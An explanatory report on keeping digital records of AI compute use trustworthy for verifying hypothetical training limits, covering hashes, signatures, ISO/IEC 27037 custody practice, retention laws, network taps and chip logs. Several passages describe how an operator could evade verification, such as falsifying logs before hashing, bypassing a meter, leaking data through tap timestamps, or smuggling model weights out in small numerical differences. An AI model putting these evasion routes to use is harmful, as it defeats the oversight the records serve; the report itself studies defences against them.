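# Chain of custody and long-term integrity of digital records of AI compute use

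## What are records of AI compute use, and who relies on them?

A compute record is any digital record of what AI chips did, when and for whom. Compute means processing power, and it is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Data centres produce compute records every day for billing, maintenance and debugging. Regulators care about them because a limit on compute is one of the few limits on AI development that an outsider might be able to check. Unlike code and data, which are easy to copy and hide, chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power. About 90% of the most advanced ones come from a single company, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

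Suppose that a group of states bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP from January 2027. In 2036, a former engineer tells the body that polices the ban that a cluster of 20,000 chips carried out such a run in 2027. The operator denies it. It scrapped the chips long ago, and most of the staff have left. The remaining evidence is mainly files: signed statements from the chips, fingerprints of the traffic between them, training logs, electricity readings and the declaration that the operator filed at the time. The operator has held most of these files for nine years and has as strong a reason as anyone to alter them. No such ban was in force in December 2026, but a real agreement would face every difficulty in this case.

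### Prover, verifier and inspectorate

The operator is the prover, the party that runs the chips and must show that it complied. A verifier, such as a regulator, a rival government or an auditor, checks the prover's claims. An inspectorate is the body that an agreement appoints to act as verifier and to receive records. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the inspectorate for nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agency uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about themselves.

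Some verifiers need to distrust the prover much more than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assume that the cheating party is a state with ample resources. MIRI's *Summary* of that report, from March 2026, adds that some of the tools would be excessive for domestic use, because domestic companies tend to be less willing to break the law. A state can also pressure the electricity supplier or the firm that built the meter. A record good enough for a national regulator may therefore be of little use to a rival government.

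Provers rely on the records as well. An operator that did nothing wrong in 2027 has few other ways of showing it in 2036.

### The kinds of record

An attestation is a statement signed by a device about its identity, software or activity. It can show that a particular chip was running a particular program. Some recent Nvidia chips already support a version of this called confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker. According to MIRI, current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's secret key and faking its location. An attacker with the key could also fake anything else the chip signs with it. One proposed remedy is a second, tamper-proof processor beside the AI chip, which could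 save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

Chips that train a model together exchange a great deal of data. A network tap, a device on the cables between them, could take a fingerprint of this traffic and store only that. The fingerprints alone reveal nothing about the work. To use them, the prover discloses what it says it ran, a trusted computer repeats part of the job, and the verifier compares the results. Scher and Thiergart call finding such a computer "a tall order", since both sides must believe that it will not leak the secrets in the workload. The volume of traffic is a cruder record but still useful, because training across many chips needs far more bandwidth than answering users' questions in text.

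Training logs and checkpoints hold the most detail. During training, the software logs its settings, the data it has used and the model's error. It also periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A verifier with two successive checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat that stretch of training and check whether the first checkpoint leads to the second. Developers already keep these files so that they can restart training after a crash. But the operator's own software writes the files, so a dishonest operator can falsify them, and they contain the trade secrets that operators least want to share.

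Power readings are attractive because they come from outside the computation, though they cannot show what the chips were computing. Wasil and colleagues describe how a verifier could roughly estimate the FLOP a data centre performed from the energy reaching it, but warn that the estimate may reveal only large violations. An operator could also mask its power consumption or build the data centre inside a power plant. The UN board's list of devices that could be fitted to existing hardware includes tamper-detecting meters, which could authenticate their readings and show that they had never been opened.

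The last type of record is the declaration, the operator's own account of how many chips it has, where they are, and what work they did for which customers. A declaration is weak evidence on its own, but it commits the operator to specific claims that the other records can contradict.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to combine all this, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as it can, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Invented figures for the 2036 case illustrate the method. Twenty thousand chips running for a year supply about 175 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. An operator that can substantiate 150 million chip-hours of other work or idleness has only 25 million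 left over, too few for the forbidden run. If it can substantiate only 100 million, the remaining 75 million would be enough.

The electricity readings provide a second check. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would use about 97 gigawatt-hours. If an accurate site meter showed only 60 gigawatt-hours for the whole year, that would rule out the run. A reading of 200 gigawatt-hours would neither confirm the run nor rule it out, because lawful work could use the same amount of electricity.

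### Hashes, commitments, signatures and certificates

Four cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme for protecting such files.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Capitalizing one letter changes the whole hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

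A commitment is a hash that a sender hands over now to bind itself to data it will reveal later. For example, in 2027 the operator sends the inspectorate the hash of a training log but keeps the log itself. In 2036 the operator produces the log, and the inspectorate hashes it and checks whether the result matches the 2027 hash. If the committed data are easy to guess, such as a number of chips between 1 and 20,000, the inspectorate can hash every possibility and find the number before it is revealed. To prevent this, the sender adds a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals both together later.

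A digital signature is a value made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, uses remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign a reading whose hash is 4, a power meter computes 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can compute 16^3 = 4,096 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If someone altered the reading so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would not match. The scheme is safe only while nobody else can work out the private key, and anyone who can split 33 into 3 times 11 can do so. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can split on today's computers, though quantum computers or new mathematics might make it possible.

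A public key is a number, and nothing in it shows whose it is. A public-key certificate is a signed statement by a trusted body that a given key belongs to a given holder for a given period, for instance that this key belongs to meter 93 at the northern substation from 2026 to 2029. An inspectorate that relies on the certificate has to trust the body that issued it, whose own key may need a certificate from someone else. The chain ends at a key that the inspectorate accepts without further proof, often the manufacturer's.

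### Integrity, authenticity and truth

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since some known moment. It has authenticity if it comes from the source it names. It is true if its content was correct when it was created.

If the hash of the signed reading from meter 93 matches in 2036, the file is intact. If the signature and certificate are also valid, the reading came from that meter, provided that nobody had stolen its key. But if the operator ran a second cable around the meter in 2027 and fed half of the cluster through it, the reading would pass all these checks and still leave out half of the cluster's electricity use. Similarly, an operator can label a training run as customer service in its log and hash the log the same evening. The false entry will then pass verification for as long as the hash function holds.

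Cryptography can show at most that a record is authentic and has not been altered. Establishing that the record is true takes an inspector who looks for a second cable, a repeat of the computation, a comparison with records that the operator did not control, or a person who was there. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, partly because they can bear on almost any claim. The records must also be complete, since an operator might hand over a thousand true entries and leave out the one that matters. The usual defence against this is a log built on a tree of hashes.

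### What the law required in December 2026

No treaty limits what AI chips may compute, and no international inspectorate collects compute records. The schemes from Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, and the UN board are proposals, even where parts of the hardware exist. Experts disagree on whether the more ambitious hardware can work between rival states. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both.

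The binding rules come from the European Union and from individual countries. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one sign that a model is general-purpose, which is a thousandth of the limit in the 2036 case. If a provider does not know how much energy it used, Annex XI allows it to estimate the figure from the compute. An energy figure estimated this way cannot be used to check the compute figure, because any error in the compute figure carries over into it.

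Companies may sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. It calls for signatories to keep the documentation as evidence of compliance and to have it "protected from unintended alterations", which covers accidents but not the owner's deliberate edits. The measure encourages them to follow established technical standards but does not call for hashes, signatures or copies held elsewhere.

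The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. *Article 12* requires that such a system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime, *Article 19* requires the provider to keep those logs, and *Article 18* requires it to keep the technical documentation. The logs describe how a finished system behaves in use, so they contain little information about training.

In the United States, the pressure to keep these records comes from export controls. A January 2026 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, requires companies seeking licences for AI chips to list remote users in China and several other countries. A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop buyers from evading chip controls by renting the same chips in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final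 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. This threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, and a later change of use can also trigger the requirement. To show that it stayed below the threshold, an operator needs to know how much capacity it provided to each customer and who owns that customer.

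### How long the records have to last

| Rule | What the company must keep | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years from market entry; the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of model documentation | 10 years from market entry |
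| US export rules | Records that the export regulations require | 5 years from the last relevant event |

The code's safety provisions are similar. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives minimum retention periods of ten years for risk management records and five years for incident reports. The US retention period, in BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* (1996, last updated February 2025), runs from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. Once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, however old it is.

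These rules leave large gaps in the 2036 case. Export papers for chips delivered in early 2027 could lawfully be destroyed in 2032, four years before the request. Model documentation would have to be kept until 2037 if the model went on the market in 2027. But the ten years run from market entry, and a developer that broke a ban would be unlikely to market the resulting model, so the period would probably never start. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market. Annex XI and the transparency chapter set no retention period for the training logs, checkpoints and meter readings used to compile the summary figures.

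Legislators tend to require that records be kept for as long as someone can still bring a case. When the United States doubled the limitation period for sanctions violations from five years to ten, the responsible Treasury office extended its record-keeping rule to match, as the export-software firm Shipping Solutions reports. Disputes can also concern periods when nobody thought the records mattered. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position, and Morrison Foerster notes that it also makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so a data centre may now need customer usage records from 2024 that it saw no reason to keep.

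An agreement between states could need its records for longer than any of these periods. Scher and Thiergart's approach begins with a count of the existing chips, which inspectors then track. Every later calculation of unexplained chip-hours depends on that count, so the records behind it have to stay believable for as long as the agreement lasts, which may be decades.

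## What does a chain of custody have to show?

A chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. The practice comes from physical evidence, and *Digital Evidence Bag Selection for P2P Network Investigation* (2014) describes the usual procedure. An officer puts an object in a bag, seals and signs the bag, and records what the object is and where and when it was found. The laboratory's evidence store checks the bag in. An analyst who needs the object checks it out and logs every change, such as taking a sample from a fibre. According to a legal text quoted in *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007), the record should satisfy a court that it is "reasonably probable that the exhibit is authentic" and that nobody has tampered with it.

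Files need extra protection because, as *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, people can copy, move or alter them without leaving a perceptible trace. A custody record for files therefore includes hashes as well as names and seals. The inspectorate in the 2036 case would need the hash to detect that a log from 2027 had changed, and the names and times to help it work out whether the operator, a courier or its own analyst had altered the file.

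### The international standard

The main international standard for this work is *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is usually called ISO/IEC 27037. Before 2012, police forces followed their own national guidelines. According to IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), that caused trouble when investigators gathered evidence in one country and prosecutors needed it in another.

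The 2012 text is still in force. ISO/IEC closed its latest review in December 2023 without issuing a successor, and ANSI reaffirmed the same text for the United States in its edition of the *Guidelines* (2024). BSI, the British standards body, lists its edition of the *Guidelines* (2012) as current but under review, so a revision may follow.

One note in the standard is out of date. It lists MD5 and SHA-1 as common hash functions for checking that two sets of data are identical, and adds that different sets should never produce the same hash. Researchers had already published different inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and others did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. An inspectorate following the standard today would need a stronger function, such as SHA-256.

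### Identification, collection, acquisition and preservation

ISO/IEC 27037 divides the handling of evidence into four processes.

Identification means searching for potential evidence, recognizing it and documenting it. In a data centre, an inspector would list the log servers, the storage that holds checkpoints, the network taps and the electricity meters. *Praxe digitálního forenzního vyšetřování v České republice a norma ISO/IEC 27037:2012* (Veber, Smutný and Vyskočil, 2015) compares the standard with Czech police practice and explains that the search should also cover small or disguised devices and virtual ones, such as cloud services. For example, some of a training run's logs might be on a rented server in another country.

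Collection means gathering physical items that contain evidence, as when an inspector removes a drive from a log server and takes it away. The drive may also carry fingerprints or DNA from the people who handled it. BSI's *Recognition, recording, collecting, transport and storage of items*, a general forensic standard, covers those traces but leaves the recovery of the data to ISO/IEC 27037.

Acquisition means copying a defined set of data, such as all the training logs for March, while the server stays where it is. The usual method is a bit-by-bit copy, which also picks up deleted files. When copying from a running machine, Veber and colleagues recommend that the inspector bring trusted tools rather than rely on the machine's own programs, and note the time of each step from a reliable clock other than the machine's. Ideally the inspector makes a master copy and a working copy, and all later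 analysis uses copies.

Preservation keeps the evidence intact or in its original condition. It covers packaging, transport and storage, since heat, damp, magnetism and vibration can ruin a drive. The standard defines spoliation as making or allowing a change that reduces the value of evidence. Tampering is deliberate spoliation. For example, an inspectorate commits spoliation if it lets a drive of checkpoints decay in a damp store, and an operator tampers with evidence if it edits the recorded start date of a training run.

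### The people and the four handling requirements

The standard assigns this work to two kinds of people. A digital evidence first responder has the authority, training and qualifications to act first at a scene, and is responsible for the evidence collected or copied there. A digital evidence specialist can do the same job but also has the skills for more technical tasks, such as copying network traffic or the contents of working memory. At a data centre, a first responder could photograph and seal a log server, while a specialist would save the state of a training job from running chips. Veber and colleagues stress that first responders should not go beyond their competence.

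Both have to meet four requirements, which allow other people to check their work later.

Auditability means that an independent assessor can evaluate what the people who handled the records did. If an inspector copies three of a log server's 24 drives, an auditor in 2036 should be able to learn from the notes which three the inspector copied, which tool they used and why they didn't copy the other 21.

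Repeatability means getting the same result again in the same environment. If the inspector copies the finished March log twice with the same computer and tool, the two hashes should match. Reproducibility means getting the same result in a different environment, for instance when the operator's expert copies the log with other equipment.

These two tests are easy to pass for a finished file but much harder for a computation. A verifier who repeats a stretch of training on different chips may get slightly different weights, because computers round after each step and different chips may add numbers in a different order. On a machine that keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An honest operator can therefore fail an exact comparison of hashes, so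 the verifier and the operator need to agree in advance on the hardware, the order of operations or an acceptable difference.

Justifiability means that the responder can defend the choice of method. It matters most when the better method is unavailable. For example, a log that the server is still writing will have a different hash a minute later, so nobody can check the copy against the original. Veber and colleagues explain that in such cases the responder should use the best available method and document that the copy could not be verified, and why.

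### The custody record

*Nota Técnica NI CLISP 21/2024* (Baldresca and Serizawa e Silva, 2024), guidance for Brazilian federal judges, summarizes clause 6.1 of the standard, which covers the custody record. The record starts at collection or acquisition and gives each item a unique identifier. It names everyone who has had access to the item, with the date, time and place, and lists any changes. A reader should be able to tell where the item was at any moment and who had access to it.

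Annex B covers the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. It is "informative", ISO's term for guidance that adds no requirements. Transfers matter because one of the standard's aims is to help jurisdictions exchange evidence. A more recent European specification, CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), sets out a data format for evidence of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Its fields include the holder, the time and place of each transfer, details of the transport package and the status of the transfer point.

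The table shows how an inspectorate might fill in such a record for a sealed drive of training logs. All the details are invented. The fields combine those in the Brazilian summary with the notes on method, time and hashes that Veber and colleagues describe.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Item 2027-0417-A; drive serial number WX-88153 | Which object is this? |
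| Contents | Training logs of a 20,000-chip cluster, 1–31 March 2027; 18,204 files, 2.4 terabytes | What should be on it? |
| Authority | Inspection order 27/112, covering training logs only | What gave the inspector the right to take it? |
| Source | Log server 7, hall B, operator's main site | Where did the data come from? |
| People present | A. Brandt, inspector; J. Moreau, for the operator; both signed | Who can testify about the copying? |
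| Method | Inspectorate's own copying tool, version 4.2; server left running, March files closed | Could somebody else repeat it? |
| Time | 6 April 2027, 09:40–13:00 UTC, by the inspectorate's clock; server clock 41 seconds slow | When did it happen, and by whose clock? |
| Hash | SHA-256, beginning 7b1e09c4; same result for source and copy | Are these still the same data? |
| Gaps and changes | No entries for 14 March, 02:10–05:55; operator reports a disk failure | What is missing or different, and why? |
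| Seal | Number 55102, photographed at 16:35 | Has anyone opened the case? |
| First transfer | 6 April, 16:40, Brandt to two couriers; seal intact | Who was responsible on the road? |
| Second transfer | 8 April, 10:15, couriers to evidence store; seal intact | When did the store take over? |
| First access | 3 May 2027, P. Novak, to make a working copy; hash matched; new seal 55340 | Who opened it, and for what purpose? |
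| Second access | 14 February 2036, K. Ito, for the inquiry into the 2027 run; seal intact; hash matched | Is it still the item from 2027? |

The seal and the hash protect against different things. If a courier opened the case and read the operator's trade secrets, the hash would still match, and only the broken seal would reveal the breach. The hash would detect data that decayed on a stored drive, even though the seal was intact. The clock entry lets an analyst align the logs with readings from an electricity meter that keeps its own time.

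The custody record proves that the entries for the gap on 14 March were already missing when the inspector arrived, but it cannot prove that a disk failed. The gap lasts 3 hours and 45 minutes, which for 20,000 chips is 75,000 chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the 2036 case, the chips could have performed about 10^23 operations in that time, a thousandth of the forbidden run. This gap alone could not hide a violation, though a thousand like it could.

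Whoever keeps the custody record could also rewrite it. In 2036 the operator might claim that the inspectorate swapped the drive and filled in a new form. A signed copy of the form, including the full hash, would let the operator test that claim, so the inspector should hand one over before leaving. Baldresca and Serizawa e Silva recommend going further in criminal cases by making two copies of the data, one for analysis and a sealed one for the defence. In 2015 the Czech police used only handwritten signatures to tie responders to the evidence. Handwritten signatures are easier to dispute than digital ones, but an advance in mathematics can't make them all forgeable at once.

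### What the standard leaves to other standards and to the law

ISO/IEC 27037 covers evidence only until it is safely in storage. According to IsecT's guide, ISO/IEC 27041 covers whether investigators chose suitable methods and tools and used them properly, 27042 covers analysis and interpretation, and 27043 covers the wider investigation. The guide questions why the committee keeps these standards separate, since they cover parts of the same process. For compute records, 27037 would govern copying the March logs, 27041 testing the copying tool, and 27042 any conclusion about what the cluster was training.

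The standard also leaves admissibility (whether a court will look at the evidence at all) and weight (how much the evidence proves) to national law, and good cryptography does not settle either. *CUSTOS* (2026) explains that in the United States, hashes and signatures do not make a record admissible by themselves. The federal rules for authenticating electronic records also call for certification by a qualified person. Courts differ in how they treat flaws in custody. *A cadeia de custódia e a confiabilidade da prova digital* (Costa and Toffano, 2025) reports that Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça excluded evidence that came without hashes. Baldresca and Serizawa e Silva, however, advise judges that a missed step does not automatically make evidence void. States that wanted an inspectorate to rule on compute records would have to agree on their own rules for admissibility and weight.

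### How well the standard fits compute records

ISO and IEC wrote these procedures with hard drives, phones and cameras in mind, and describe the procedures as "essentially reactive measures" for investigating an incident after it has happened. They suit the sealed drive in the example quite well, because it holds one month of finished files from one server and an inspector was allowed in to copy them. But the custody record starts on 6 April and the oldest entries date from 1 March, so only the operator held those entries for the first 36 days. Perfect custody from 6 April cannot show that the logs were genuine when the inspector arrived.

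Police face the same problem with a suspect's laptop, but the owner usually did not expect the search. An AI developer under an agreement would know from the start that inspectors would read its training logs, so it could tailor them to the inspection or keep a second set.

Investigators of cloud services have struggled with a milder version of this problem. According to *Cloud Forensics* (2013), custody traditionally begins when an investigator takes physical control of a computer or disk, which is impossible in a cloud. The investigator has to rely on the provider to hand over the data, and may also have doubts about the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. The problem is milder because in most cloud cases the provider is a third party with no stake in the outcome, whereas under a compute agreement the provider of the records is the suspect. The Cloud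 Security Alliance's *Mapping the Forensic Standard ISO/IEC 27037 to Cloud Computing* (2013) surveyed these problems and how far service contracts included forensic requirements. A contract can at least oblige an operator to keep records and hand them over.

Copying everything is also infeasible. If each of 20,000 chips had a 400-gigabit-per-second network link and used it fully, the traffic would fill fifty 20-terabyte drives every second. The standard allows selective copying where a full copy is impossible. In a police search, the responder chooses files by their likely relevance, but an inspector in a data centre would depend on the operator, who designed and runs it, to explain which files matter.

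Confidentiality causes a different conflict. Veber and colleagues list it among the first responder's duties, along with integrity and availability, but they mean protecting the evidence from outsiders. An AI developer would also fear the inspector, especially one who worked for a rival state and left with a complete copy of the weights. For such files, the inspectorate might take only a cryptographic commitment and maintain a custody record for it, while the operator kept the data.

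ISO/IEC 27037 only partly covers electricity readings. It applies to data that are already digital and does not cover the conversion of analogue signals, which is how a meter turns a physical current into a number. The standard's procedures can protect the number afterwards, but an inspectorate would need calibration rules and visits to establish that the meter was accurate.

### Forensic readiness

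Forensic readiness is an organization's ability to identify, collect, acquire, preserve, protect and analyse digital evidence, built up before anyone needs it. The standard's introduction calls it "a proactive process" and leaves it out of scope. Forensic readiness fits the AI case better than what the standard does cover, because the parties know years ahead that they may have to establish whether a given cluster performed a forbidden run. They can decide in advance which records the chips, taps and meters will produce, who will receive the hashes and how long everyone must keep the files.

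The plan also has to cover when and how evidence is destroyed. *Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (2025) lists storage, transport, chain of custody and destruction as the capabilities needed to manage digital evidence. Operators would press for early destruction, because old checkpoints and logs still contain trade secrets. If an inspectorate agreed to destroy the files after five years, it would have only their hashes in 2036 and could not use them to check files that no longer exist.

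Flores and Jhumka (2017), in *Implementing Chain of Custody Requirements in Database Audit Records for Forensic Purposes*, built a small example system that creates evidence as it runs. They were concerned about dishonest insiders, such as employees of a public institution in Ecuador who used privileged accounts to make unauthorized payments look legitimate. Investigators there could examine the database, but its audit records were inconsistent. In Flores and Jhumka's design, a small program runs automatically whenever someone inserts, changes or deletes data, and writes a record to a separate forensic database. The six fields in each record are its own identifier, the time from a hardware clock, the type of change, the user, the user's role and the network address. A log of training jobs could use nearly the same fields, with "start", "pause" and "stop" as the types of event.

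The design also records the order of events without relying on clocks alone. It keeps one counter for each table of records, and each event adds one to its table's counter. With three tables, an event in the second table produces (0,1,0). An event in the first then produces (1,1,0), one in the third (1,1,1), and another in the second (1,2,1). If somebody erased the third entry, the sequence would jump from (1,1,0) to (1,2,1), with two counters rising at once. A forger who could rewrite all the later entries could hide the jump.

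Flores and Jhumka make that harder by barring any user from holding both administrator and forensic permissions, so the people who run the database cannot switch off its auditing. This separation protects an honest owner against dishonest staff, but an owner that is itself under suspicion can order both groups to change their records together. Under a compute agreement, the inspectorate would therefore have to hold the forensic role itself, or receive a hash of each day's records before the operator had a reason to change them.

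## How is a record fixed at the moment of capture?

Even with a daily hash, the operator has time to falsify a log entry. If a training job starts at 09:00 and the inspectorate receives the hash of the log at midnight, the operator has fifteen hours, and every later safeguard will preserve the false entry. The first link in the chain of custody is the weakest because a hash taken in 2027 will reveal a change made in 2030, but not a false entry made before the log was first hashed.

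A record is more secure if someone or something other than the operator hashes the data as soon as they appear. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could help in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025): security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network, and sensors for physical quantities such as power. They expect that the parties being verified could get around all three until researchers solve a list of technical problems.

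### A tap on the cable

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya that MIRI published in 2026, considers a worst case in which the prover could be a government working with all its domestic companies, and the verifier could be a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's models. The verifier therefore cannot let the prover compute the hashes, but it also cannot be allowed to see the data.

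In Cankaya's example, a request to an AI model reaches a group of AI chips through their frontend link, which connects the group to the outside world, and the answer leaves by the same link. A network tap copies everything that crosses the link, including file transfers and administrators' logins. The tap works only if data has no other way in or out, so the design also needs guards, inspections and sensors for hidden radio signals.

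The tap sorts the copied traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes one hash for each group. It does not detect where one file ends and the next begins. Cankaya keeps the tap this simple because a device with fixed circuits and no software gives an attacker very little to exploit.

The tap sends the hashes out through an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light so that the prover and the verifier receive the same hashes, and both store them. The simplest splitter is made of strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

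The prover then recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the two sets match, the tap's data contained only hashes. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the wavelength of the light or the timing of its pulses, so the prover's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it on in batches or at random times. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover did not change any hashes on the way.

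In Cankaya's design, the prover and the verifier each note when a hash arrives, so the record has timestamps from two independent clocks. The tap does not send timestamps itself, because a malicious tap could hide data in them. If it stamped each hash to the nanosecond but the prover could check the time only to the microsecond, the tap could choose the last three digits freely and send the verifier about 10 bits of stolen data with every hash. At a million hashes per second, it could leak a one-terabyte model in about nine days.

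Finally, the prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly, and writes a manifest.

### What the hashes stand for

A manifest is the prover's statement of what each stretch of hashes represents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If the verifier later challenges the first hash, the prover can look up in the manifest which two answers it has to produce.

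Cankaya proposes a public and a private version of the manifest. The public version has only general labels, such as that one range of hashes is an answer to a user and the next is a file download. The private version can include the tokens and other evidence for repeating the computation. Both are only claims until the verifier has tested samples of them against the hashes.

To make an exact repeat possible, the prover also has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). With these details, software can imitate the rounding of the original chips, so the verifier does not need the same hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed. An emulator would be especially useful in the 2036 case,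 since the operator has scrapped the chips. But the operator would have to log the batch sizes in 2027, because nobody could reconstruct them from memory later. It should also hand over a hash of the private manifest in 2027. Otherwise it could wait until 2036 and choose whichever explanation best suited the inquiry.

The number of packets per hash is a compromise. The verifier would have to repeat a month of work to check a single hash covering the whole month, but could work out the answers by guessing if each packet had its own hash, since a typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that grouping 100 packets per hash prevents this guessing.

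They also estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. In the most wasteful case, with a separate packet and hash for every token, the verifier would accumulate 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the prover 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for a year of the prover's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Using one hash for every 150 packets would reduce the verifier's hashes to about 1.3 petabytes a year. Keeping nine years of traffic for a case like the one in 2036 would cost the prover about €200 million at the same price, assuming no drives failed. Compression and better packaging could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

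### How much of the tap exists

Equipment for capturing network traffic is already in use. Cankaya points to Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, which uses 60 commercial devices to tap, timestamp and record the traffic on its network. Hashing is also fast enough to keep up. According to Cankaya and colleagues, twelve hashing circuits on part of a $4,000 chip could process about 410 gigabits per second, more than the about 320 gigabits per second that the cluster in their storage estimate would send out.

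Nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues report only a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The open questions in Cankaya's draft include how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

A more serious limitation for the 2036 case is that a tap on the frontend link mainly records requests and answers, while chips that train a model exchange most of their data with one another, inside the perimeter. Recording this traffic would require much faster taps. There would be too much of it to store, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping random samples. To tap individual chips, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Even with good samples,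 no one yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work.

The frontend tap could still reveal a secret training run when the operator tried to take the finished model out. The operator could avoid this by hiding the weights in ordinary answers. If the verifier does not repeat a computation exactly, it has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can encode the weights in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact repetition would close this channel, which is another reason to record the batch sizes.

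### Logs made inside the chip

An AI chip could also keep its own log. Baker and colleagues describe one design based on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would check which code, model and data the chip was using and sign a "workload certificate" confirming this. This offers the clearest view of what a chip did, because taps and sensors allow only inferences from outside.

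The operator might delete an inconvenient certificate. The chip could reveal this by counting its certificates in a memory that nobody can reset. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411, one is missing. The chip could also limit its own functions unless the verifier confirms receipt of the latest certificates.

Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software. No software can yet find a model's weights in memory if the operator has disguised them. Security is also a basic problem, because the chip that does the work also reports on it, and the operator holds the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

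### Training transcripts and weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes combining a log on the chip with records kept by the operator. The firmware (the chip's built-in control software) would occasionally pause the chip and hash the part of the model's weights in its memory. The pauses would come at random times, so the operator could not swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The operator would also keep a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints, and give the verifier a hash of it. The verifier would later repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to the weights the chip hashed.

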